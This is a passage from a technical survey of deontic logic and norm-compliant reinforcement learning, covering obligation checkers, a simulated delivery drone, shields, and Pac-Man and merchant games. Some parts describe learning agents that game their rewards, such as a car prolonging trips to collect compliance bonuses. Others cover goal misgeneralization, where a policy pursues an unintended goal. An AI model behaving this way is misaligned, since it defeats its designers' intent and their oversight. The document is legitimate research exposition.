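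The model also learned less about the students' tastes than the table suggests. The search could separate dull formulas from promising ones but could barely rank the promising ones. Across all the formulas, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. Among the search's own formulas it was only 0.16, and for three of the four students it was close to zero.

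Two of the formulas it found show what such an audit can reveal. The first was for a student who cared about the goal:

⊗[α cstit: ¬P≤0.6[◇ square 14]]

Here "P≤0.6" means that the agent's chance of reaching the goal is at most 0.6 under every possible policy, and the formula denies this. So the agent ought to see to it that at least one way of carrying on still gives it a better than 60% chance of reaching the goal. The obligation doesn't require the agent to reach the goal with a probability above 0.6, and, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge, the agent meets it whichever first move it makes. This is much weaker than the obligation the students had hoped to find, which was to reach the goal reliably.

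The second formula, for a student interested in the agent's particular decisions, looks less relevant and turns out to be more informative:

⊗[α cstit: P≥0.6[◇ square 15]]

The agent can leave the starting square only towards square 5 or square 15. A first move towards 15 succeeds 70% of the time, which is enough to satisfy the formula whatever happens next. No other first move is enough, so the formula describes the optimal agent's first move. Judging by how the squares are numbered, the route towards 5 runs along the cliff, so the agent seems to prefer the safer side.

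Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report several weaknesses in the search. It tended to settle on one topic that a student had rated highly, proposing variations on it and neglecting other topics. It learned slowly if the first ten formulas were all dull. It also had trouble learning that a true formula with a tight bound, such as "at least 0.9", is more informative than the same formula with a looser one, such as "at least 0.3".

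The narrowing matters most because Shea-Blymyer and Abbas promise, in the video summary published with their work, to cover norms beyond those an evaluator thought to check. A search that follows a person's ratings may lead her back to norms she already had in mind. The study did not test this, since nobody hid a fault in cliff-world's reward to see whether the students would find it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say in a footnote that cliff-world has no ethical content, and they recommend trying more complex systems whose states have more meaningful labels.

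### What a robot pursues and what it ought to do

There is an obvious objection to calling any of these formulas obligations. The checker derives them from the reward, so a bad reward produces bad obligations. Take the car that is following a van, in the version where closing up is worth 10 if the van drives on and 0 if the van brakes and the cars crash. Suppose the van brakes 1% of the time. The expected values are then:

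- closing up: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9
- holding the gap: 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 5 = 8.96
- dropping back: 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.98

Under Expected Act Utilitarianism, the car ought to tailgate, whereas the older logic permitted it to keep its distance. The designer could fix this by giving the crash a value below −94, but she could not learn from the logic that 0 was far too high. Such rewards are realistic, as Knox and colleagues found when they checked published ones.

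A more basic objection is that, on this approach, a robot can violate its obligations only by failing to maximise its own reward. The robot has an obligation if optimal behaviour satisfies it and, as Makarova and Abbas put it, meets the obligation if it actually acts optimally. A robot that perfectly maximised a terrible reward would therefore violate none of its obligations. People usually take norms to come from outside the agent, as Shea-Blymyer notes in his survey. On that view, an agent can violate an obligation by doing exactly what it was built to do.

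Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have a reasonable reply. Their logic is not committed to any ethical theory, and by "has an obligation" they mean that an agent acting optimally is trying to bring something about. They intend the checker for audits, where "the car ought to tailgate" is a finding about the reward. A designer can recognise that statement as wrong much sooner than she would notice a missing −94. The surprised designer of the nurse robot is supposed to change the reward rather than accept that nurses should rush.

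The reply works for this purpose, but the vocabulary can still mislead. A hospital manager who read in a safety report that the robot "has an obligation to speed" could easily think somebody had approved the speeding. "The reward favours speeding" would be harder to misunderstand.

Even "trying to bring something about" overstates some of the results. The agent in cliff-world passes through square 15 only because it is on the way. Similarly, in the older logic, a limit on a motor's energy use could become an obligation by accident. The person reading the list has to separate the agent's goals from its means and side effects.

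Makarova and Abbas, working in the same research group, later distinguished a robot's mission reward, which it earns for doing its task, from a deontic reward, which scores how well it respects the norms. Their example is a home-care robot that reminds someone to take her medication, helps her in and out of the shower, and makes breakfast. Its mission reward favours finishing quickly. People expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days and the medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days, and they think she may linger over her coffee. If the quickest order put the medication first, obligations derived from the mission reward would put it first too. Makarova and Abbas therefore attribute the obligations to the deontic reward.

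This meets the objection in principle, because the mission no longer determines what the robot ought to do. But nobody has the second, deontic reward. Makarova and Abbas start from a formula that states the norm and treat the reward as implicit in it. They also suspect that some norms cannot be expressed as a step-by-step reward, since researchers have proved this for rules in a related logic. One could instead assign a value to each whole history, but that requires a criterion for which histories deserve a high value, and the natural way to state that criterion is a logical formula. This is circular, because the formula was supposed to follow from the values. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this seems to make the deontic reward unnecessary, which goes against the logic's basic idea that obligations come from utilities.

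### Conflicts that the logic cannot represent

An audit in this logic will never find that a robot has conflicting obligations, because the logic rules them out. If the robot ought to see to it that A and also ought to see to it that not-A, then every optimal action guarantees both. But no action can guarantee both, because an action is a nonempty set of possible histories, and A cannot be both true and false in the same history.

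Suppose two patients, Ana and Ben, call the nurse robot at once and it can reach only one of them in time. If helping either is worth 8, both actions are optimal, and the robot ought to help Ana or Ben but has no obligation to help either one specifically. If helping Ana is worth 8.1 and helping Ben is still worth 8, it ought to help Ana and has no obligation to Ben. Most nurses would think they owed something to both patients and had to let one down, and perhaps that they should apologize. Shea-Blymyer acknowledges in his survey that the older logic cannot express true moral dilemmas, and the new one cannot either. He mentions logics that tolerate contradictions as a possible remedy, but using them means giving up principles that most logicians accept.

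Two machines cannot have conflicting obligations either. If a nurse robot ought to keep a door open, a cleaning robot cannot have an obligation to keep it shut. A robot has an obligation only if it can guarantee the result whatever the other robot does, and they cannot both guarantee opposite results. A hospital could still give the two robots incompatible instructions, and its staff would want to know about the conflict.

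The tools that found the conflict between ALMI's smoke and fall rules do better here because they compare rules as people wrote them. By the time someone audits a reward, every such conflict has already been resolved in its numerical values. The audit can show which rule takes priority in a case the auditor checks, but not that the rules conflicted.

### The optimal policy and the trained one

The checker works out the optimal behaviour from the model and the reward, then derives the obligations from that behaviour, without examining the trained network. In cliff-world this makes little difference, because a program can find the optimal policy exactly. But training in a large and varied environment usually produces a policy that is only close to optimal in the situations it has met, and a policy can come very close while pursuing a different goal.

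*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) names and defines this failure. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to be optimising some other reward. The definition excludes incapable behaviour, such as a robot merely bumping into walls.

A policy can score almost perfectly in training and still fail in a new setting. In a hypothetical case, a nurse robot earns 10 for reaching the patient who called, and in 999 of every 1,000 training runs that patient's bed is beside the window. Always going to the window earns 9.99 on average, while going to the patient earns 10, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may produce either policy. In a new ward with no beds near the windows, the window policy would still move the robot skilfully, but to the wrong place. Given a model of that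 ward and the same reward, the checker would base its analysis on the policy of going to the patient, even if the robot had learned to go to the window.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) supports this with a proof that approximately maximising expected reward permits such a policy. Minimising the worst expected regret across environments would rule it out, if training included wards like the new one. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets in an environment and the most that any policy could get there, and the window policy's regret in the new ward is 10. In experiments on generated grid worlds, the standard method of training on randomly varied environments produced misgeneralisation. Methods based on regret were more robust, though they did not always find a policy that minimised the worst expected regret.

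An engineer can avoid the gap by checking the trained policy directly. The policy fixes what the robot does in each state, so only chance affects what happens next, and a tool such as PRISM can calculate how likely the robot is to help its patient. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expected this check to be straightforward to program, but they left it for later because they had not worked out how it would affect the logic. The check still requires a model of the ward that is accurate and small enough to search.

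Running both checks would help an engineer find the source of a fault. If optimal behaviour includes helping the patient but the trained robot goes to the window, she should look at the training. If optimal behaviour includes speeding down the corridor and the trained robot does so, more training will only make it speed more reliably, so she has to change the reward or constrain the policy.

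## A delivery drone: changing a trained policy to meet an obligation

When a reward favours behaviour that nobody wants, an engineer can constrain the policy instead of changing the reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried this in 2024 with a simulated drone that carries biohazardous cargo across a city to a hospital in high wind. One passage describes the cargo as a heart for transplant.

*Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a workshop paper by Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024), models the city as a small grid. In each cell the drone picks one of four directions. It moves that way 70% of the time and slips in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 in every other cell. Once it arrives, it stays at the hospital and keeps earning points, so its expected utility can reach 142.

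The quickest route crosses a children's playground, where a leak would be especially harmful. A drone that simply maximises its reward avoids the playground on only about 1% of flights, because the way round is almost twice as long. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore gave it an obligation:

⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75[¬◇playground]]

This means that the drone, α, ought to see to it that it has at least a 0.75 chance of never entering the playground. The obligation includes a probability because no policy can avoid the playground every time in such wind. The highest possible chance of avoiding it is 0.998.

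They chose not to add a penalty for the playground to the reward because a reward often has to balance several requirements already, and each new moral conflict makes the balance more arbitrary. Keeping the reward unchanged also lets them measure how much the obligation reduces mission performance.

### Obligations that cover a whole policy

The "s" in "s-stit" stands for "strategic". The 2022 version of the logic covered only an agent's first action, so it was poorly suited to a rule about a whole flight.

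A strategic obligation also covers the agent's later choices. A policy is optimal if every action in it is optimal, and the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A if every optimal policy guarantees A. In the version of the earlier betting example where the best plan is to wait and then abstain, the agent has a strategic obligation to abstain even before it has waited.

By this definition, however, the drone's reward gives it no obligation to avoid the playground. Its optimal policy crosses the playground on about 99% of flights, so under the logic the drone would have a strategic obligation to cross with a probability of at least 0.9. The obligation to stay away comes from the designers. Changing the policy leaves the reward the same, so the changed drone still has no obligation to stay away and only satisfies the formula inside the obligation. Makarova and Abbas later fitted such obligations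 into the logic by assuming a second, unstated reward.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a checker for strategic obligations. It finds an optimal policy, deletes every action that policy does not use, and passes the remaining model to Storm, an existing model checker. The definition refers to every optimal policy, but the checker examines only one, chosen by a fixed rule if there is a tie. If two routes were equally good and only one crossed the playground, the checker's result would depend on that rule.

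To test the checker on a large model, they used the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart has to keep a hinged pole upright. The model came from recordings of a cart moving at random and had 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. They wrote 20 formulas about the cart's position and the pole's angle. They list times for seven obligation checks, each of which took between 21 and 25 seconds. These results concern only speed, because the cart-pole problem has no ethical content.

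The checker can also handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas put a high reward on a checkpoint in the drone's city, which obliged the drone to reach it with a probability of at least 0.7. Then they forced the drone to move north, towards the playground. The checker confirmed that from there the drone ought to return to the start, with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it could try again.

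The test depends on treating the move north as the violation. Strictly speaking, one slip does not violate the original obligation, since a drone with a 0.7 chance of success may fail on three flights in ten. An obligation that includes a probability applies to the policy, and a single flight cannot show that the policy violates it. A designer who wants the drone to make amends after a bad flight must therefore specify which event counts as a failure.

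### Three ways to change the policy

The drone's policy consists of 64 probabilities, one for each of four directions in each of 16 cells. For each probability, a program can calculate how a small change would affect both the drone's chance of avoiding the playground and the drone's expected utility. The 64 effects on each quantity form its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the policy to raise that quantity fastest.

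Line search, one of three methods that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared, blends two policies rather than following the gradients. It moves in 100 steps from the policy that is best at avoiding the playground to the policy with the highest utility. The chance of avoidance falls steadily along the way and drops below 0.75 about halfway. Utility also falls at first and recovers only after about step 40, probably because a drone that mixes two routes wastes time going back and forth between them. None of the blends that met the obligation had a higher utility than the pure avoidance policy.

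The average-gradient method starts from the high-utility policy and moves it in a direction halfway between the two gradients. The drone then avoids the playground almost every time, which is more than the obligation requires, and utility drops to just under 110. The method does not use the threshold, so in another problem the resulting policy might not meet it.

The alternating method does use the threshold. The program follows the gradient for avoidance while the chance of avoidance is below 0.75, and the gradient for utility otherwise. It also calculates only one gradient at each step.

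| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | about 0.01 | 142 |
| Line search | close to 1 | about 110 |
| Average gradient | close to 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating gradient | about 0.75 | nearly 120 |

The alternating method makes the chance of avoidance swing slightly above and below 0.75, so an engineer has to check the final policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also varied how many probabilities the program adjusted at each step. When it adjusted only the most influential one, the drone still crossed the playground almost every time. When it adjusted 16 or more, every run reached 0.75, with a final utility between 107 and 119.

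Abbas and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about 90 seconds, based on 300 gradient calculations of 0.3 seconds each. They think a drone could adapt to a new obligation while in service, but they want more experiments first. A real city would have far more than 16 cells.

### A rule with an exception

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried a rule that forbids the drone from flying over the playground unless it visits the checkpoint, where someone inspects its cargo. They treated this as a choice between two policies. Avoiding the playground gave a utility of just under 120 and visiting the checkpoint gave less than 40, so they kept the policy that avoids the playground.

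The checkpoint policy did badly because the drone has no memory. Its action depends only on the cell it is in, so it cannot take the quick northern route after an inspection and a different route before one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the checkpoint policy would have been the better choice if the drone could remember the visit. More generally, *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) points out that even restricted kinds of probabilistic formula can require policies with memory and random choices. For formulas in general, no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable policy exists if policies may depend on everything that has happened so far.

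The formula also permits more than the rule in words does. It requires a drone with at least a 0.75 chance of entering the playground to have at least a 0.9 chance of visiting the checkpoint. A drone that crossed the playground on 70% of its flights and never had an inspection would comply. So would one that crossed first and visited the checkpoint afterwards. A formula that requires an inspection before every crossing has to specify the order of events on each flight.

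### Training behind a filter

The drone's program was given every reward in advance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested agents that had to discover the rewards, in 24 random grid worlds of 12 by 12 cells. Each world had 10 blocked cells, 10 pits that deducted 10 points and ended the run, 10 coins worth 5 points each, and a goal worth 10. The agent's obligation was to have a probability above 0.75 of avoiding all the coins. They chose this obligation because it conflicts with the reward.

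During exploration, a filter called a shield blocked any action that would have violated the obligation. With the alternating method, the agents' average chance of avoiding the coins rose and then levelled out a little below the threshold. The size of the shortfall is unclear because the threshold is 0.75 in the formula and main text but 0.70 in the graph's caption, which describes the curve as levelling out below 0.70. With either threshold, the agents did not meet the obligation on average, although some of the 24 may have.

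In a second test, the agents trained behind the same shield but were updated only to increase utility. For some initial guesses about the rewards, the average chance of avoiding the coins fell below 0.2 once the shield was removed. The shield had stopped the agents from reaching coins, so their training didn't teach them to avoid the coins. A hospital robot could fail the same way if it trained in a building where the door to the patients' room was always locked. It might steer towards that door thousands of times without doing harm, and nobody would notice the problem until someone left the door open.

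An engineer who uses a shield in training therefore has to keep using it after deployment or train the policy to meet the obligation without it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that the alternating method would let engineers remove the shield, which would save computing power. Removing it from these agents would have been premature, since their average was still below the threshold.

### Improving the policy one state at a time

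In June 2025 Makarova and Abbas published another method, which adapts a standard algorithm called policy improvement. Their policies contain no random choices, so the robot always takes the same action in a given state. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. In each state, it calculates the chance of satisfying the formula if the robot takes a given action once and then follows the current policy. It discards any action whose chance is below the threshold.
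3. It picks the remaining action with the highest expected utility and adopts it if it improves on the current one.
4. It repeats this until it has gone through all the states without making a change.

Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that the algorithm always stops at a local optimum. A policy is a local optimum if it satisfies the formula and no change in a single state can improve it without violating the formula. They argue that every policy along the way satisfies the formula, and that the changes must end because each one raises utility and there are finitely many policies.

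The first of these claims does not hold for the algorithm as written. Suppose a hospital robot ought to reach the ward with probability at least 0.9. From the pharmacy it can go to the ward or to a charging dock, and from the dock it can only return to the pharmacy. Its initial policy is to go to the ward, where it stays and earns 1 point per step. Each visit to the dock earns 5 points.

The algorithm tests sending the robot from the pharmacy to the dock. Under the current policy the robot would come back from the dock and then go to the ward, so the algorithm calculates a 100% chance of reaching the ward and keeps the action as an option. It then adopts the change because going to the dock earns more. But the new policy applies every time the robot is in the pharmacy, so the robot now shuttles between the pharmacy and the dock and never reaches the ward.

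In other cases the algorithm is too strict. The obligation concerns the robot's chance of success from the start, but step 2 applies the same threshold in every state. Imagine that the wind blows a drone into a side street on one flight in ten, and that the quick way out has only a 0.5 chance of missing the playground. If the drone always avoids the playground on its other flights, taking the quick way out leaves its overall chance of avoidance at

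0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

This is well above 0.75, but the algorithm would discard the action because 0.5 is below 0.75. Recalculating the chance from the start after each proposed change would solve both problems, although it would take more computing.

The tests used two small models. In the first, which had four states, the algorithm found the best possible policy. In the second, which had six, a robot on a grid had to reach a target cell with a probability of at least 0.3. The algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while an exhaustive search found one worth 78.71. The better policy differs in only two cells. Its chance of reaching the target is 0.5 from the start but zero from one of those two cells, so the strictness of step 2 may have kept the algorithm from finding it.

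Makarova and Abbas also let the algorithm sometimes choose at random, which can help it escape a poor local optimum. On a harder formula for the same six-state model, the best setting found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs. With unlimited time, the random version would eventually try the best policy, but they admit this is hardly better than brute force. They leave finding a method that guarantees the best policy to future work.

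### Comparison with constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP is a standard way to keep a requirement separate from a reward. It has a cost as well as a reward, and the learner maximises expected total reward while keeping expected total cost below a limit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say their problem differs because constrained MDPs discount future costs, while the drone's obligation limits an undiscounted probability.

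With a discount factor of 0.95, entering the playground at step 30 counts as only 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, of an entry. A drone could therefore do this on every flight and stay within a discounted limit of 0.25.

Even without discounting, a limit on expected cost can disagree with a limit on probability. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) notes that a policy with a low expected cost may still have a considerable chance of an unsafe run. Here are two invented policies for the drone, where the cost is the number of steps it spends over the playground:

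| | Flights that enter the playground | Steps there on each such flight | Average steps per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Policy B | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |

A exceeds a limit of 0.45 steps per flight but meets the drone's obligation, which allows it to enter on at most 25% of flights. The reverse is true of B. The right limit depends on whether the harm comes from entering at all or from the time spent inside.

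Still, the drone's problem is closer to existing work than Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common types of constraint. One of them, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, as the playground obligation does. They describe it as hard to solve directly. Many researchers instead limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is safe because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state can't exceed that number. But this limit can be needlessly strict. For example, a limit of 0.25 expected unsafe steps would rule out Policy A.

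An engineer can also turn the drone's problem into a constrained MDP by adding to each state a record of whether the drone has already entered the playground. If the first entry has a cost of 1 and later entries have a cost of 0, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of entering. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, use this kind of construction for missions with a fixed number of steps. The engineer therefore doesn't need deontic logic to optimise the drone's policy under this obligation, and neither of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's gradients involves the "ought" operator. The logic is more useful for stating obligations and checking which ones a reward implies, including those that arise after a violation.

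### Who should choose the threshold

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose 0.75 for their experiments. They say that in practice the number should come from a risk analysis and reflect how much risk the stakeholders will accept.

They introduced a probability because of the wind, but the wind accounts for very little of the 25% allowance. A drone that avoided the playground as far as possible would still enter it on 0.2% of flights. The other 24.8% are avoidable crossings, which the obligation permits because they save time. The alternating method uses nearly the whole allowance because crossing the playground is quicker than going round it.

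Schmid and colleagues describe the same effect in a simulated delivery robot that must reach its target safely with a probability of at least 0.6. Under the usual method, the robot saves energy by giving up on some deliveries and takes a long, safe route on the rest. Their alternative counts only the energy used in safe, successful runs, so the robot gains nothing by failing. This reduced the average energy used per successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7.

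Applied to the drone, their method would not count the utility of any flight that crossed the playground. They designed it for disasters such as plane crashes, after which the flight's fuel use no longer matters. It suits the drone less well, because a heart flown over the playground can still save a patient.

A risk analysis would have to turn the probability into consequences. Suppose the hospital receives 20 flights a day and the cargo leaks on one playground crossing in 10,000. With a threshold of 0.75, drones may cross the playground five times a day, so a leak would occur there about every five and a half years. With a threshold of 0.998, they may cross about once every 25 days, and a leak would occur about every 700 years. In the drone experiments, utility was about 10 points lower with near-certain avoidance than with avoidance at 0.75. Someone would have to work out what those 10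 points mean in minutes of delay and harm to patients.

Engineers can estimate the wind and the leaks, and doctors can estimate the harm from delay. Neither group should decide alone how much risk of a leak the children may bear, because it is the patients who gain from the faster route. A public body that answers to both the patients and the children, such as a city council or an aviation regulator, would be a better choice. It might also prefer to limit crossings per year rather than per flight, because under a per-flight limit the hospital could double its flights, and with them the crossings, while the drones still met their obligation.

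## Game-playing agents: training under written norms

The delivery drone had only one obligation, but written norms usually come in sets, in which one rule makes an exception to another or applies only after a violation. Since 2021, Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and colleagues at TU Wien in Vienna have developed several ways to make a learning agent follow such sets. They test these methods in simple video games, where violations hurt nobody and a program can count them.

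### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In the arcade game Pac-Man, a character eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After it eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts are "scared" for a while and it can eat them too. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a version that awards 10 points for a pellet, 200 for a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. The agent loses 1 point at each step and 500 if it runs into a ghost that isn't scared. They then imposed a "vegan" norm that conflicts with this reward by forbidding Pac-Man to eat ghosts. The norm lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

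To enforce it, they added a program called the normative supervisor, which acts before the trained policy at every step:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and a list of possible moves.
2. It translates these into logical facts and passes them, with the norms, to a theorem prover called SPINdle.
3. It removes every move that would violate a norm.
4. The policy picks the remaining move with the highest predicted score.

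The policy itself doesn't change, so an engineer can edit the norms without retraining the agent.

Pac-Man can only move in four directions or stop, so the norms have to connect "eating a ghost" to those actions. Constitutive norms do this by stating that one thing counts as another. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within one cell of the cell Pac-Man would enter. This rule is deliberately cautious, since the ghost may move away.

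When every move violates at least one norm, the supervisor scores each move by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and chooses the move with the highest score. This treats all norms as equally important. A hospital robot using this method would hit a visitor, which violates one norm, rather than block a doorway with its alarm sounding, which violates two.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested a "vegetarian" game, in which Pac-Man may eat only one type of ghost. They achieved full compliance there after adding norms they had identified from the supervisor's log. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, cite averages of 0.02 and 0.04 violations from supervisor tests published in 2022.

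The supervisor is limited because it checks only the next move. The policy still steers Pac-Man toward scared ghosts because it learned that they are worth 200 points, and the supervisor intervenes only when one is within reach. Pac-Man can therefore comply with the norm at every step and still reach a position where every move violates it.

### Rules that override other rules

SPINdle uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. A strict rule in this logic has no exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless something speaks against it, and people can rank one rule above another in case they conflict. Here is an invented set of defeasible rules for the hospital robot at the door of the room where patients sleep:

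- **Rule 1.** The robot ought to stay out.
- **Rule 2.** If a patient inside calls for medicine, the robot ought to go in. This overrides rule 1.
- **Rule 3.** If an emergency team is working inside, the robot ought to stay out. This overrides rule 2.

To derive an obligation, the prover must first find a rule that supports it and whose condition holds. It must then check that every rule for the opposite obligation either has an unmet condition or ranks below an applicable rule supporting the original one.

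| Situation | Rules whose conditions hold | What the robot ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody calls, no team inside | 1 | Stay out |
| A patient calls, no team inside | 1 and 2 | Go in |
| A patient calls, team inside | 1, 2 and 3 | Stay out |

If nobody had ranked rule 3 against rule 2, the prover would derive neither obligation in the last case. The rules would therefore not produce the kind of contradiction that the careless reading of "unless" caused for the dressing robot.

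The logic also has rules called defeaters, which block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. They are useful for permissions. For example, "If a nurse invites the robot, it may go in" would block rule 1 without obliging the robot to enter. The hospital could add this without rewriting the other rules. SPINdle's log would show which rules determined the outcome of each case.

### Why temporal logic struggles

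Engineers already had tools for training agents to satisfy formulas in temporal logic, the language of the stop-sign and school-bus formulas. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) asked whether these tools could handle norms.

They first proved that no temporal formula can represent "ought" itself. Suppose a formula meant "the robot ought to stay out" and were true of exactly the runs in which the robot stays out. Its negation would mean "the robot may go in". No run can violate a permission, so the negation would be true of every run. The formula and its negation would then both be true of any run in which the robot stays out, which is impossible.

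A formula can still describe the runs that comply, such as "always, if a patient calls, the robot goes in". But temporal logic cannot let one rule override another, so the writer must build every exception into the formula's conditions. Neufeld and colleagues automated this step with an algorithm that tests every combination of facts against the defeasible rules. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

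Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a deeper problem. The gentle murder, a standard example in philosophy, has two rules: you ought not to kill, and if you do kill, you ought to do it gently. If a formula requires obeying both rules, it allows only runs without killing, and the second rule makes no difference. If it also accepts runs that violate the first rule but obey the second, a gentle murder is as acceptable as no murder. The two rules need three grades, for no killing, gentle killing and any other killing, but a formula only sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable.

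Neufeld and colleagues show the effect in a game they designed, in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them through a forest to a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight them or hand over its goods. Its norms are to stay out of dangerous areas and, if it is in one, to hand over the goods. It cannot reach the market without crossing one dangerous area, but it can avoid the other.

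| Method | First dangerous area | Second dangerous area |
|---|---|---|
| Formula requiring compliance with both norms | Never gets past it | Never gets there |
| Formula requiring only the second norm | Enters | Enters |
| Normative supervisor | Enters and hands over the goods | Avoids |

The first two results come from analysing the formulas and choosing the best permitted path by hand, because the software for enforcing them was still under development.

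Formulas about places and possessions can also forbid too much. To stop a merchant that already has wood from felling another tree, Neufeld and colleagues wrote a formula that forbids the merchant to be at a tree at one moment and at a piece of wood the next. The formula would also forbid walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood was already lying.

### Penalties for violations

An agent needs norms during training to learn to avoid violations several moves ahead. In a dissertation on the supervisor, Neufeld distinguishes checking a trained agent's moves from using the theorem prover to guide learning. The second approach, described in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), penalizes the agent whenever the prover finds a violation. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the agent learns separate predictions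 of future reward and future violations, then uses both to choose an action. Running the prover at every step makes training slow.

A method that needs fewer resources adapts the restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The original version, described in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), gives a learning agent extra reward for satisfying temporal formulas. This can go wrong when a norm has a condition. *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an AIhub article by the Vienna researchers, gives the example of a car that must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. The car satisfies this rule whenever there are no pedestrians, so it can collect rewards by prolonging its trip on empty roads.

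*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives an example where no reward for obeying a norm produces the intended behaviour. A merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for delivering it. It must not take wood from trees, and it receives a bonus r at each step where it does not violate this norm. With a discount factor of 0.9, r has to exceed about 103 for the merchant to earn more by leaving the tree alone than by taking the wood. But if r exceeds about 60, the merchant earns more by staying among bandits and collecting the bonus until the game ends than by finishing its journey.

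Their normative restraining bolt therefore gives no reward for compliance and deducts points for each violation. A small automaton tracks each norm and resets after a violation, so that a later violation costs points too. For the merchant facing bandits, Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack:

- staying out costs nothing
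- entering and handing over the goods costs 5
- entering and fighting costs 125.

These are the three grades that a single formula could not express. After 5,000 practice games, the merchant handed over its goods in the unavoidable area and stayed out of the other. In another test, Neufeld and colleagues forbade the merchant from taking wood unless it had none. They set a penalty of 100 for the violation and a reward of 100 for the exception, so that the reward cancelled the penalty. The merchant took wood exactly once.

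They chose the penalties by trial and error. Like the fixed penalty for entering the patients' room, these penalties could stop working if the other rewards changed. Changing the norms also requires retraining, and the best-scoring policy is not guaranteed to violate the norms as little as possible.

### Ranking the norms

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) addresses these faults by making each norm a separate objective in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). People rank the norms, and a program calculates the penalties. From all possible policies, the method keeps those with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then narrows these to the ones with the fewest expected violations of the second, and so on, with the mission considered last. The ranking resembles that of traffic rules in a rulebook, but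 it shapes the policy during training.

Neufeld and colleagues prove three main results. First, if every situation offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises violations of every norm. Second, if people rank the norms from first to last, there is a policy that respects the ranking, even when norms conflict. Third, with the calculated penalties, every policy that maximises the combined reward respects the ranking.

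To find the penalties, the program first collects the policies that would be optimal under some choice of penalties. It then solves a set of inequalities for the smallest penalties that put the desired policy ahead of the rest.

The guarantee covers optimal policies, which training may only approximate. It also uses a discounted count of violations, as in a constrained MDP, so later violations count less. A policy that commits two violations much later can therefore score better than one that commits a single violation immediately.

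The method worked as intended in three versions of the merchant game:

| Norms | Calculated penalties | What the merchant did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset (ranked first); avoid dangerous areas | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second |
| Avoid dangerous areas; hand over the goods if attacked | 2.9 and 67.7 | Handed over the goods in the first area and avoided the second |
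| Do not take wood, except that after 15 steps it may do so if it has none | 88.1, cancelled by the exception | Left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, then took no more |

In the first version, the more important norm has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already earns points for reaching the market, whereas avoiding danger means giving up resources. The size of a penalty therefore doesn't show how important its norm is. The penalties in the second version are a little over half of the 5 and 120 that the researchers chose by hand.

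Because the agent learns a separate prediction for each norm, an engineer can switch a norm off and on again without repeating the training, although the penalties may need recalculating. Adding a norm the agent has never trained with still requires training. The proofs do not cover behaviour immediately after a switch, since the stored predictions are based on the agent continuing to follow the policy it learned.

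Calculating the penalties takes a lot of time and memory. For the two norms about sunset and danger, on one small map, it took about two and a half hours on a computer with up to 256 GB of memory.

### Larger games and looser rankings

In 2026 Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler replaced the tables of predictions in earlier versions with neural networks, which can handle far more situations. They also gave up strict ranking, arguing that if avoiding collisions ranks first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because any journey carries some risk.

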